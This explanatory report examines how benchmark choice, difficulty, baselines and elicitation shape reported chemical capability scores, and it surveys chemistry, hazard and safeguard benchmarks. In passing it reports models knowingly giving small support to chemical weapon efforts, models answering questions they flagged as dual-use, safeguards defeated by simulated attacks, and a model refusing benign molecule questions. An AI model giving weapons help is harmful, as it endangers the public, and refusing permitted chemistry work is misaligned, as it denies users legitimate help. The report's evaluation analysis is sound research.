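# How the choice of benchmarks affects measured chemical capability in AI models

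## What is being measured when a model's chemical capability is reported?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge body of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Such models have become useful in chemistry, where they explain reactions, interpret the output of chemical software and suggest why an experiment failed. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers test how well models do this and publish the results, mostly as percentages. Other people use the percentages to compare one model with another, or this year's models with last year's. But the percentages depend on which tests the evaluators chose as well as on the models, and separating the two effects requires some vocabulary and one equation.

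### Benchmarks, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which evaluators give to many models. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarizes the institute's tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. It includes results from Chemistry QA, a benchmark of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design, laboratory techniques and general chemistry. The institute keeps the questions private.

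A score of 60% on such a benchmark could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the questions are. Evaluators therefore often add a human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same questions. For Chemistry QA, the institute tested people with relevant PhDs or equivalent professional experience, and they scored 48%. A model that scored 60% could be described as scoring a quarter higher than the baseline or as getting four in ten questions wrong, and the two descriptions leave different impressions.

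Scores also depend on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. Chemical capability here means the best a model can do in chemistry, so weak elicitation leads to an underestimate. The institute acknowledges that its own results may generally understate what the models could do.

Nobody can observe capability directly, so even a well-run test gives only evidence about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest, and the benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. If a model could answer exactly half of all possible questions of a certain kind, its score on a random sample of 280, each marked right or wrong, would typically differ from 50% by about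 three percentage points. Yet of the 445 language-model benchmarks the paper reviews, which cover many subjects, only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, and only 32.4% with a comparison to a human baseline.

The wording of questions also adds noise. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, tested seven open models on naturally reworded versions of items from eight benchmarks. Accuracy on a given item changed by 10 to 50 percentage points on average from one phrasing to another. The models had between one and seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the size of the effect may be different for those. Even so, a leading model's score on one phrasing of a question is probably only one of many it could get with other phrasings.

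Some errors remain no matter how many items a benchmark has. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows two terms for them from psychological testing. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the capability, as a quiz on chemical facts leaves out the planning of an experiment. Construct irrelevance occurs when something other than the capability affects the score, as when a scoring program rejects a correct answer because it is in the wrong format. Researchers nevertheless often report benchmark results as though they were the capabilities themselves, as Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

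### Why evaluators test chemistry for safety

The points so far apply to benchmarks in any subject, but chemistry gets extra attention because the same knowledge serves medicine, industry and people who want to do harm. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning those weapons. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an OPCW working group, found that AI tools for planning syntheses and predicting the properties of molecules speed up legitimate research and could help the organisation anticipate new threats. It also found that misuse of the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals.

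Researchers who directly tested whether a model helps people make a chemical weapon might break the treaty or national security law, so they often use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out this legal risk and also notes that chemical risk has been evaluated less than biological risk. Assessments of chemical capability therefore rely heavily on a fairly small number of chemistry benchmarks.

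Developers use benchmark results to decide what safeguards a new model needs. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Government institutes use the results to inform ministers and officials about the state of the technology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. It argues that governments and independent experts need this information to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Regulators may also come to rely on scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that any rule based on benchmark results should require companies to disclose the benchmark's age, the difficulty of its items, and whether anyone has checked that the items had not leaked into the training data.

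### Skill, hazardous knowledge and willingness

Reports of a model's chemical capability mix up three quantities: general chemical skill, hazardous knowledge and willingness to help.

General chemical skill is what a working chemist would recognise as competence, and Chemistry QA largely tests this. Hazardous knowledge is narrower. A hazard benchmark tests knowledge or skill that its designers chose for its possible relevance to chemical harm. Willingness is whether a model gives harmful help when asked. Evaluators measure it with a safeguard benchmark, usually scored by refusal rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

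The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's knowledge from its willingness to share it. Its evaluators used WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice hazard benchmark, and scored it by likelihood, meaning that a program checks the probability the model assigns to each printed answer and counts the most probable one as its choice. The model never writes a reply, so it has no real opportunity to refuse. A high score therefore shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge in conversation. The report adds that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to produce chemical weapons.

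*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses both kinds of benchmark. It treats higher accuracy on three benchmarks of dual-use chemical knowledge as a sign of higher risk, and a higher refusal rate on two safeguard benchmarks as a sign of greater safety. Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct, a small open model, refused only 31.1% of the requests in one of the safeguard benchmarks. An average of all five percentages would be meaningless, because a rise could reflect either higher risk or greater safety.

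One quantity can also distort the measurement of another. When evaluators give a model a hazard benchmark in ordinary conversation, any questions it declines to answer lower its score, even if it could have answered them correctly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score comes from limited capability, poor elicitation or active safeguards. In their standard, they therefore ask developers to state which safety measures were active during the test.

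Poor chemical skill can also distort measures of safety, because a model that fails to understand a harmful request cannot comply with it and may look safe as a result. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a suite of chemistry benchmarks with a separate refusal test, sorts each response into one of five outcomes. Two of these, failing to identify the compound and identifying it wrongly, are failures of skill, so the benchmark leaves them out of the refusal rate. It also leaves out cases where the model refuses only after disclosing part of the answer. It does not rank models by refusal rate alone, since a model that refuses everything is as badly adjusted as one that refuses nothing.

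News coverage rarely includes these details. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that two of its models had, in certain computer-use settings, knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts toward chemical weapon development. This finding was about the models' willingness to help and would hold even if their chemical skill had not changed, but a hurried reader could think the models had become better at chemistry.

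### The score curve

Suppose now that evaluators have settled on one quantity, say general chemical skill, and want to know how much a new model has improved. The gain in points depends heavily on how difficult their benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between a model's capability and its expected score with an S-shaped curve:

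score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. It is high when the items are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one needs little more capability to solve the rest, and low when the benchmark mixes easy items with very hard ones.

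The table gives the scores of a model with C = 2.0 and its successor with C = 2.5 on four imaginary benchmarks. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, half a unit is roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 (1.97) and OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort (2.51). The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so half a unit represents about eleven months of progress. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the pace in chemistry may differ.

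| Benchmark | Difficulty D | Slope α | Score at C = 2.0 | Score at C = 2.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 2 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 |
| Well matched | 2.25 | 2 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24 |
| Well matched, wide mix of items | 2.25 | 1 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12 |
| Very hard | 4.5 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but its score rises by 3 points on the easy benchmark and 24 on the well-matched one. A developer who published only the easy result or only the very hard one would seem to have made almost no progress.

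The steepness of the curve at a score s is α × s × (1 − s), which is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. With α = 2, a small gain in capability raises the score at a rate of 50 percentage points per unit of capability in the middle of the curve, but only 9 points per unit at 95.3%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains a capability index built on this curve, also notes that a wide range of capabilities corresponds to much the same score near 0% and 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

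Comparing odds instead of percentages removes the distortion, at least between benchmarks with the same slope. The odds of a correct answer rise from about 20 to 1 to about 55 to 1 on the easy benchmark, and from about 0.6 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1 on the well-matched one with α = 2. Both increase by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Counting wrong answers reverses the impression that the percentages gave, because they fall by 62% on the easy benchmark and by only 39% on the well-matched one.

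The curve is a simplification. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, a model that guesses will score about 25%, so the real curve starts there, and mistakes in the answer key can keep its top below 100%. More seriously, the equation assumes that a single number describes a model. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false, and they found models that did better on coding and worse on images than the curve predicted. A model could likewise be strong in one branch of chemistry and weak in another, and would then score differently on two chemistry benchmarks of equal difficulty.

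### Benchmark selection

A published result reflects benchmark selection, which is the choice of which benchmarks, which versions of them and which subsets of their items to include. This choice is made before any model is tested. It need not involve bad faith, since an evaluator may use a benchmark because it is free or because last year's report used it.

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues called the dependence of rankings on the choice of tasks the "benchmark lottery". *Position* (2026), a paper on what evidence a claim to be state of the art requires, lists it among several known weaknesses of benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured the effect by simulation, repeatedly drawing sets of 1,000 items from a large pool under four different rules for the mix of subjects. Changing the mix shifted the scores and ranks of the same models, and in some comparisons it reversed which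 of two models ranked higher.

The standard check is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under other reasonable choices to see how far the result moves. If a report averaged the easy benchmark and the well-matched one with α = 2, it would show the successor model gaining about 14 points. The gain would be 24 points without the easy benchmark and 3 without the well-matched one. Readers who saw all three figures would know not to put much trust in the 14-point gain.

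The imaginary example set the true gain at half a unit, but real evaluators have only the scores. When they report that a model has reached some level in chemistry, or has gained ten points on its predecessor, how much of that result comes from the choice of benchmarks? Why does the result depend on that choice, and which analyses can separate this effect from a real change in the model?

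## Which chemistry and hazard benchmarks are in use, and what does each ask?

General tests of language models contain little chemistry. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) counted only two chemistry tasks among the 204 in BIG-bench, a well-known public collection. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that developers often quote, has more chemistry, but it also covers biology and physics, and the 70% expert baseline that OpenAI gives for it combines all three subjects. Researchers and companies have therefore built benchmarks for chemistry alone, which now range from school exercises to decisions about which drug candidate to pursue.

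### ChemBench and its 19 chemists

Mirza and colleagues built ChemBench to cover much of what universities teach undergraduate and graduate chemists. The team produced 1,039 of its 2,788 questions by hand and the rest semi-automatically, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original author checked each question. There are 2,544 multiple-choice questions and 244 open-ended ones. Each has a label for the skills it needs: knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition (roughly, agreement with chemists' preferences). Partly correct answers earn no credit.

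The name "ChemBench" covers several tests. Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*, which anyone can run, has 2,786 questions, the original set minus two duplicates. Users can run each of its nine topics separately. Mirza and colleagues also offer ChemBench-Mini, a varied subset of 236 questions for cheaper testing. A developer could reasonably call a result from any of these a ChemBench score.

ChemBench's best-known finding comes from comparing models with chemists. *Behind the ChemBench Paper* recounts that the team had been collecting questions without knowing whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be a good score, so they asked colleagues to take the test. Nineteen chemists answered the questions in ChemBench-Mini, with web search and drawing software allowed on some of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist.

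The test suited the models in one respect. The chemists had different specialities but had to answer questions from across the subject, whereas a model has learned from text about every branch of chemistry. The effect is largest on questions from the exam for a German certificate in chemicals law. GPT-4 answered 71% of the sampled questions correctly and the chemists 3%, presumably because few chemists know such regulations by heart.

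The test gave the chemists an advantage by showing them drawings of the molecules, while the models received SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a single line of characters. One type of question was about how many signals a compound would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on the molecule's symmetry. Symmetry is easier to see in a drawing, and o1-preview got only 22% of these questions right. The study shows that the best models of 2024 could answer more of this mix of questions than any of the 19 chemists, but not that the models were better chemists.

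### School problems and calculations

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) contains about 4,100 questions from school-level material, arranged in four tiers. The first tier comes from online quizzes, the next two from Indian textbooks for grades 9–10 and 11–12, and the hardest from a national entrance exam for engineering colleges. The top two tiers cover the same syllabus, but the models' accuracy was on average 13 percentage points lower on the hardest tier. Baranwal and Vyas attribute the drop to exam questions requiring several linked steps. The hardest tier contains 56% of the questions, so an overall ChemPro score mostly reflects performance on exam questions.

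ChemPro has no true human baseline. Baranwal and Vyas note that the top 100 students in the underlying exams typically score 97–100% in chemistry, which they call an indirect proxy. Those students never took ChemPro.

Calculation is a small part of most chemistry benchmarks. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, found only 10 computational chemistry problems in MMLU, a widely used general benchmark, and 14 in another, OlympicArena. They count a problem as computational only if it requires a formula and a worked numerical answer, which excludes balancing an equation or counting hydrogen atoms. Their own benchmark has 350 problems that meet this definition.

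QCBench takes 250 of its 350 problems from five existing benchmarks, including ChemBench, so high scores on both QCBench and ChemBench partly reflect the same problems. Because 187 of the problems are in physical chemistry, Xie and colleagues also made a balanced subset with 12 problems from each of seven fields. They first labelled problems as easy, medium or difficult by their length in words and symbols, a crude measure of difficulty, and later had a language model judge it again.

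Numerical answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers because chemists round their results, and two correct calculations can end in slightly different numbers. Xie and colleagues therefore mark answers both strictly and with some tolerance. Baranwal and Vyas similarly count either exact matches or answers within about 10%. A "percentage correct" on either benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

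### Molecular structure and reasoning in several steps

A larger group of benchmarks concerns molecular structure. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, which has 816 short-answer questions on organic chemistry. A model has to construct each answer, such as the systematic name of a molecule given in SMILES, so it cannot find the answer by eliminating wrong options.

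Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, went further in the same direction. Their benchmark has 203 new free-answer questions, mainly on organic chemistry, grouped into 50 bundles. The questions test six abilities:

- recognising types of reaction
- working out a structure from context
- calculation and counting
- relating structure to properties
- predicting which of several possible products will form
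- thinking in three dimensions

Software checks the structures that a model writes, and another language model grades the written explanations. Each score is an average over eight attempts.

Hu and colleagues report two scores. The scope score is the share of all points earned. The depth score rewards a model for getting through a whole bundle of connected questions, and for each such bundle it is

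depth = 2 × s × sin³(πω/2)

where s is the number of points earned in the bundle and ω is the fraction of it completed. A model that completes half a bundle gets only about 18% of the available depth points, and one that completes four-fifths gets about 69%. Only 23 of the 50 bundles have this connected design. If only those can earn depth points, even a perfect model would fall short of 100%, because the published scores divide by twice the points in the whole benchmark.

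ChemInsight scores depend heavily on the ability to write molecules in SMILES notation, since performance on questions with SMILES answers accounted for about 82% of the variation in overall score among the ten models tested. A model that understood a reaction but made an error in writing the product would get no credit for the structure. Human experts had a scope score of 36.3%. Hu and colleagues use "experts" to mean chemistry majors at top-ranked universities, so the baseline probably describes very good students, not experienced research chemists.

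SUPERChem, from Peking University, has a similar baseline, with second-year chemistry majors there scoring 40.3% without books. Its 500 questions cover structure and properties, reactions and synthesis, principles and calculations, and experimental design and analysis. Nearly 100 staff and students built the benchmark from non-public exams and adapted scientific papers, to make memorised answers less useful.

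SUPERChem has two features that most chemistry benchmarks lack. Every question comes in a text-only version and a version with images, so evaluators can see whether images help. The benchmark also scores reasoning by comparing the steps a model writes down with checkpoints in an expert's solution. Two models with similar accuracy can have different reasoning scores, and the university's researchers suspect that the lower-scoring model relies on shortcuts.

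### Choosing compounds and predicting experiments

MedChemBench, which OpenAI announced in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* on November 20, 2026, tests how well a model decides what to try next in early drug research. It has 99 problems taken from 117 published papers and patents. In a typical problem, the model receives a biological target, some compounds and part of the experimental results, and must interpret the results or choose a next step.

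According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (IT之家, 2026), MedChemBench graders check four things: whether the model assembled a molecule correctly, whether the evidence supports its explanation, whether it ranked and selected compounds as the problem required, and whether its predicted properties match those in the original source. The largest of the benchmark's seven categories, integrated lead selection, has 48 problems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*).

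Despite that, selection seems to carry little weight in the total. OpenAI's best model earned 84.5% of the credit overall, but only 50.4% for ranking and selection and 47.0% for numerical properties. If the total pools the credit from all four parts, these two make up at most about 31% of the available credit, even assuming the model scored perfectly on the other two. The overall score therefore mostly reflects performance on structures and explanations.

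The problems are also historical. A model may have read the paper that contains the answer, and OpenAI says it cannot rule this out.

*onepot-Bench 0* avoids this difficulty by using unpublished results from the laboratory of its maker, a company that automates the synthesis of small molecules. In one task, the model sees the starting materials, target and conditions of a reaction and predicts whether it worked. The task includes 80 reactions of each of eight types, and half of each type succeeded, so guessing gives about 50%. In the other task, the model sees two runs that differed only in their catalyst and picks the one that succeeded.

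The company used a simple statistical model as the baseline instead of human performance. This model beat the language models on almost every type of reaction, but it had learned from the company's own data, an advantage that an outside chemist would not have had.

The same suite contains an easier test called ChemAbacus, which has 800 questions about single molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has or what it weighs. Chemists would normally use software to answer these questions, but the models answer without tools. The makers regard success on the test as probably necessary for practical work but not sufficient.

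*Crucible* (2026) lets models use such software, giving them 75 tools for 1,078 test tasks in areas such as molecular design, synthesis routes, simulation and the analysis of measurements. The tasks come from 18 sources, including ChemIQ. For one family of tasks, *Crucible* started with about 1.77 million recorded reactions, filtered them to 621,724 candidates and kept 150.

### Hazard benchmarks

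Far fewer benchmarks measure hazardous knowledge. The usual public one is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, released in 2024. It has 408 four-option multiple-choice questions. They are meant to test knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous itself, which is why the benchmark is called a "proxy". The format mainly tests whether a model recognises a correct statement. It cannot show whether the model could plan a series of steps or find out why one failed.

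DualChem, released in October 2026, comes closer to practical work. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, made it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions written by chemistry experts on subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures, purification, validation and information management. The wording of each question doesn't show whether it comes from a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm.

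Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders cannot check them or the marking. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models adapt to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need their own (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Accuracy on DualChem's questions measures hazardous knowledge and skill. Scale separately examined whether models recognised a question as dual-use, how severe they judged it to be, and whether they refused to answer. Models often recognised the risk and answered anyway. Scale also compared people working with and without a model. Those without one had bachelor's degrees in chemistry and scored about 32%.

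### Safeguard benchmarks

ChemSafetyBench is the largest chemical safety benchmark, with more than 30,000 prompts. The prompts are derived from about 1,700 controlled substances, according to *A Safety Benchmark for Chemistry LLMs*, a researcher's notes on the work. Each asks about a chemical's properties, the legality of using it, or how to synthesize it. Some use adversarial wording to test whether a model's safeguards hold.

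The examples in *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) show that the three groups measure different things. In the first two, a model fails by giving false reassurance, such as telling a user that a poisonous pesticide is harmless. A model with better chemical knowledge should do better on these. In the third, a model fails by giving accurate, detailed help that it should have withheld, so more knowledge makes a failure worse. An average of the three would therefore combine knowledge and caution in a single score.

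SOSBench, from 2025, covers six scientific fields, including chemistry. Its 3,000 prompts draw on real laws and regulations, and its main measure is how often a model gives a harmful response. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, runs a narrower benchmark on chemical weapons. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attacker defeats a model's safeguards in one attempt, for each of 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the items private.

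None of these results measures how much chemistry a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model with the highest score on MedChemBench, had a failure rate of only 1.4% on Gray Swan's benchmark. A high failure rate doesn't show competence either, because a model can agree to help and then give wrong instructions.

A model's refusal rate can also change while its knowledge stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from biology, where the research organisation SecureBio repeatedly gives models the same prompts. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results were flat over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57% in early November. Adjusted safeguards are a much more likely explanation than a sudden gain in biological knowledge.

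Refusals lower scores on ordinary chemistry tests as well as on hazard benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 38 of the 800 ChemAbacus questions at low reasoning effort and 75 at high effort, although the questions concern only basic properties of molecules. onepot-Bench 0 therefore reports two scores for the model. One counts refusals as wrong answers, and the other passes the refused questions to a different Anthropic model. The second score shows what a customer of both models would get, but neither score measures only Fable 5's chemical ability. Mirza and colleagues had earlier found that refusals slightly lowered ChemBench scores on some topics.

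A model's ability to act on what it knows is also separate from its knowledge and its willingness to share it. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of the field, recommends that a model connected to laboratory equipment be able to propose a step but not have the authority to carry it out. Safeguard benchmarks that examine only conversations cannot test such controls.

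### Coverage and gaps

The table brings the main benchmarks together, along with Chemistry QA, the UK AI Security Institute's private test.

| Benchmark | Type | Items | Scoring | Origin and access | Human baseline | Main coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | General | 2,788, mostly multiple-choice | All or nothing | Exams, databases, new questions; public | 19 chemists, on 236 items | Recall, structure, some calculation |
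| ChemPro | General | About 4,100, multiple-choice and numerical | Exact, or within about 10% | Public school and exam material | Indirect: 97–100% for top exam candidates | Recall, calculation |
| QCBench | General | 350 numerical | Strict and tolerant | 250 from other benchmarks, the rest from textbooks | — | Calculation |
| ChemInsight | General | 203 free-answer, in 50 bundles | Scope and depth | Newly written | 36.3%, probably chemistry majors | Structure, reactions |
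| SUPERChem | General | 500, with or without images | Accuracy and reasoning steps | Non-public exams, adapted papers | 40.3%, second-year chemistry majors | Structure, calculation, some experiment design |
| MedChemBench | General | 99 problems | Credit in four parts | Published papers and patents | — | Structure, choice of compounds |
| onepot-Bench 0: ChemAbacus | General | 800 short-answer | Exact, or within a range | Private questions on public molecules | — | Structure, calculation |
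| onepot-Bench 0: laboratory tasks | General | 640 reactions, plus pairs of catalysts | Right or wrong | Private laboratory data | Statistical model instead | Outcomes of experiments |
| Chemistry QA | General | More than 280 open-ended | Percentage score | Private | 48%, PhD-level | Laboratory techniques, experiment design |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazard | 408 with four options | Percentage correct | Public | — | Recall |
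| DualChem | Hazard, with separate safeguard results | 600 questions | Accuracy; refusal and risk judgement apart | Private | About 32%, chemistry graduates | Design, procedures, purification |
| ChemSafetyBench | Safeguard | More than 30,000 prompts | Correctness and safety | Built from lists of controlled substances | — | False reassurance, harmful help |
| SOSBench | Safeguard | 3,000 prompts in six fields | Share of harmful responses | Built from laws and regulations | — | Harmful help |
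| Gray Swan | Safeguard | Simulated attacks | Chance of failure in one attempt | Private | — | Harmful help |

SUPERChem compares models with second-year students working without books, while ChemBench compares them with chemists who could look some things up but were often answering questions outside their own field. Because the human baselines differ, the same model could be "above human level" on one benchmark and below it on another even if its abilities are consistent.

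Existing benchmarks cover recall and molecular structure well, and at least one is devoted to calculation. The choice of compounds is tested only in the catalyst task of onepot-Bench 0 and for a minor share of the credit in MedChemBench. Laboratory troubleshooting, which means finding out why an experiment went wrong and what to change, has the weakest coverage. Chemistry QA comes closest to testing it, and DualChem and the experimental part of SUPERChem touch on related skills, but Chemistry QA and DualChem are private. *LabOPBench* (2026), a new benchmark of laboratory decisions that uses more than text, may begin to fill the gap.

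The benchmarks also contain few images, although chemists constantly interpret spectra, diagrams and the appearance of a flask. Baranwal and Vyas converted the images in their source questions into text, Xie and colleagues left out problems that needed images, and Hu and colleagues list the lack of visual material as a limitation of ChemInsight.

Hardly any of the benchmarks let a model try something, see the result and try again. MedChemBench allows a single attempt without tools or feedback, and the onepot-Bench 0 tasks end with one prediction. Crucible is an exception, but its experiments run in software. OpenAI considers the current MedChemBench close to saturation and has proposed a version in which models could look things up, run calculations and revise their work over several steps.

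## How far do results for the same model differ from one benchmark to another?

A model's scores on two chemistry benchmarks often differ by 20 to 50 percentage points. Model rankings are more stable. When several models were tested on the same benchmarks, about four in five pairs of models kept the same order from one benchmark to the next.

### Models with more than one score

Few published results compare the same model across several chemistry benchmarks. *CHEMSETS*, a paper that compares chemistry models on a shared suite of tasks, observes that developers typically assess a new model only on tasks they trained it for. The best public comparison is the *ChemSets Leaderboard* from ML-JKU, a machine-learning group at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Its top seven entries come from five downloadable models. Two are OpenAI gpt-oss models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort, and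 three are Alibaba Qwen3 models. All seven entries have scores on ChemIQ, on Ether0 (problems made to test a chemistry model of the same name) and on SymMolic, apparently the group's own questions. The group has since replaced this leaderboard with one for a newer benchmark.

Scores for other models come from separate publications. GPT-5 was tested on both ChemInsight and Peking University's SUPERChem. For GPT-5.5, Aesop Academy (2026) gives a MedChemBench score that OpenAI announced in June, and LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology* gives a score on TxBench-PP, whose 100 tasks come from a neighbouring field and require models to draw conclusions from laboratory data. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, each have two MedChemBench scores. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives their scores on an internal version of the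 benchmark, and *OpenAI、創薬化学でAIを試す評価基準「MedChemBench」公表 最新モデルは84.5％* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives their scores on the version OpenAI published in November.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Other scores | Gap in points | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ether0, 18.9% | ChemIQ, 65.6% | SymMolic, 57.2% | 47 | High effort |
| gpt-oss-120b | Ether0, 15.9% | SymMolic, 43.1% | ChemIQ, 36.9% | 27 | Medium effort |
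| gpt-oss-20b | Ether0, 13.5% | SymMolic, 51.1% | ChemIQ, 47.4% | 38 | High effort |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ether0, 10.0% | SymMolic, 33.8% | ChemIQ, 20.8% | 24 | Medium effort |
| Qwen3-Think-235B | Ether0, 9.2% | ChemIQ, 65.5% | SymMolic, 50.1%; ChemInsight scope, 15.1% | 56 | Reasoning on; ChemInsight run separately, apparently on the same model |
| Qwen3-Think-30B | Ether0, 4.1% | SymMolic, 34.8% | ChemIQ, 31.7% | 31 | Reasoning on |
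| Qwen3-32b | Ether0, 2.8% | SymMolic, 28.2% | ChemIQ, 22.6% | 25 | Reasoning on |
| GPT-5 | ChemInsight scope, 21.5% | SUPERChem, 38.5% | — | 17 | Thinking mode; high effort |
| GPT-5.5 | MedChemBench (June), 25.1% | TxBench-PP, 55.3% | — | 30 | Not stated; run as an agent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MedChemBench (September), 47.4% | MedChemBench (November), 59.8% | — | 12 | Best at any effort; maximum effort |
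| GPT-6 Astra | MedChemBench (September), 49.3% | MedChemBench (November), 83.8% | — | 35 | Best at any effort; maximum effort |

Results still differ between benchmarks when each score is compared with a human baseline. GPT-5 scored 38.5% on SUPERChem, which is 96% of the second-year students' score, but its 21.5% on ChemInsight is 59% of the experts' score. Both human groups were chemistry majors at leading universities.

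Different settings account for some of the gaps between separately run tests. More reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120b's ChemIQ score from 36.9% to 65.6%. On the November MedChemBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.4% with no reasoning and 59.8% at maximum effort. For models that work as agents, the surrounding software also affects scores. Scale AI found that changing only the setup raised some agents' scores on its drug-discovery benchmark by as much as 17 points. Two results under the same model name may therefore not be comparable. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last of ten models on ChemInsight, where it ran without its thinking mode, but Peking University reported that with thinking on, the model's accuracy on SUPERChem was similar to that of the leaders.

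The newest models are the hardest to compare. In OpenAI's launch table, the MedChemBench row is blank for Claude and Gemini models. TakeOverBench tracks AI capabilities that could be dangerous, and the most recent model with a ChemBench result on its *Chemical weapons development* page is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 66%. The same page lists DeepSeek-R1 at 1%, far below much weaker models and below the score expected from guessing on a mostly multiple-choice test. This is almost certainly a failed run or a data error, so this report's table omits DeepSeek-R1 even though it also has a ChemInsight score.

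DualChem has no row either, because Sehwag's announcement did not match any score to a named model. It said that more than 30 models averaged about 50% and that the best reached about 67%. The average model therefore scored well above the chemistry graduates, who scored about 32% without help. On ChemInsight, even the best of ten models scored below the human baseline. The two benchmarks were given to different models and different people, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the questions alone.

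### Differences inside one benchmark

MedChemBench scores are easier to compare, because OpenAI ran eleven of its own models on the same 99 problems at the same effort settings, with ten answers per problem. At the highest setting they all shared, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2% and GPT-6 Luna 35.0%. OpenAI later added GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 84.5%.

Press accounts disagree about which Astra earned the scores for individual skills. Faisal credits them to GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model does not appear in OpenAI's paper, and both 日本時事新聞 and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) attribute the pattern to GPT-6 Astra. Its results were:

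| Part of MedChemBench | Share of total credit | GPT-6 Astra's score | Scores of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | 37.5% | 95.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol 47.3%, GPT-6 Luna 12.4% |
| Scientific explanation | 35.8% | 91.1% | — |
| Ranking and selecting compounds | 17.5% | 50.4% | All eleven between 43.6% and 52.8% |
| Predicting numerical values | 8.9% | 47.0% | All eleven between 37.7% and 47.0% |

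GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6 Luna by 83 points on structure, but it can be no more than 7 points ahead on choosing compounds, where at least one of the eleven models did better than it. On this evidence, a drug company that wanted help deciding which compound to make next would have little reason to prefer the model with the higher total.

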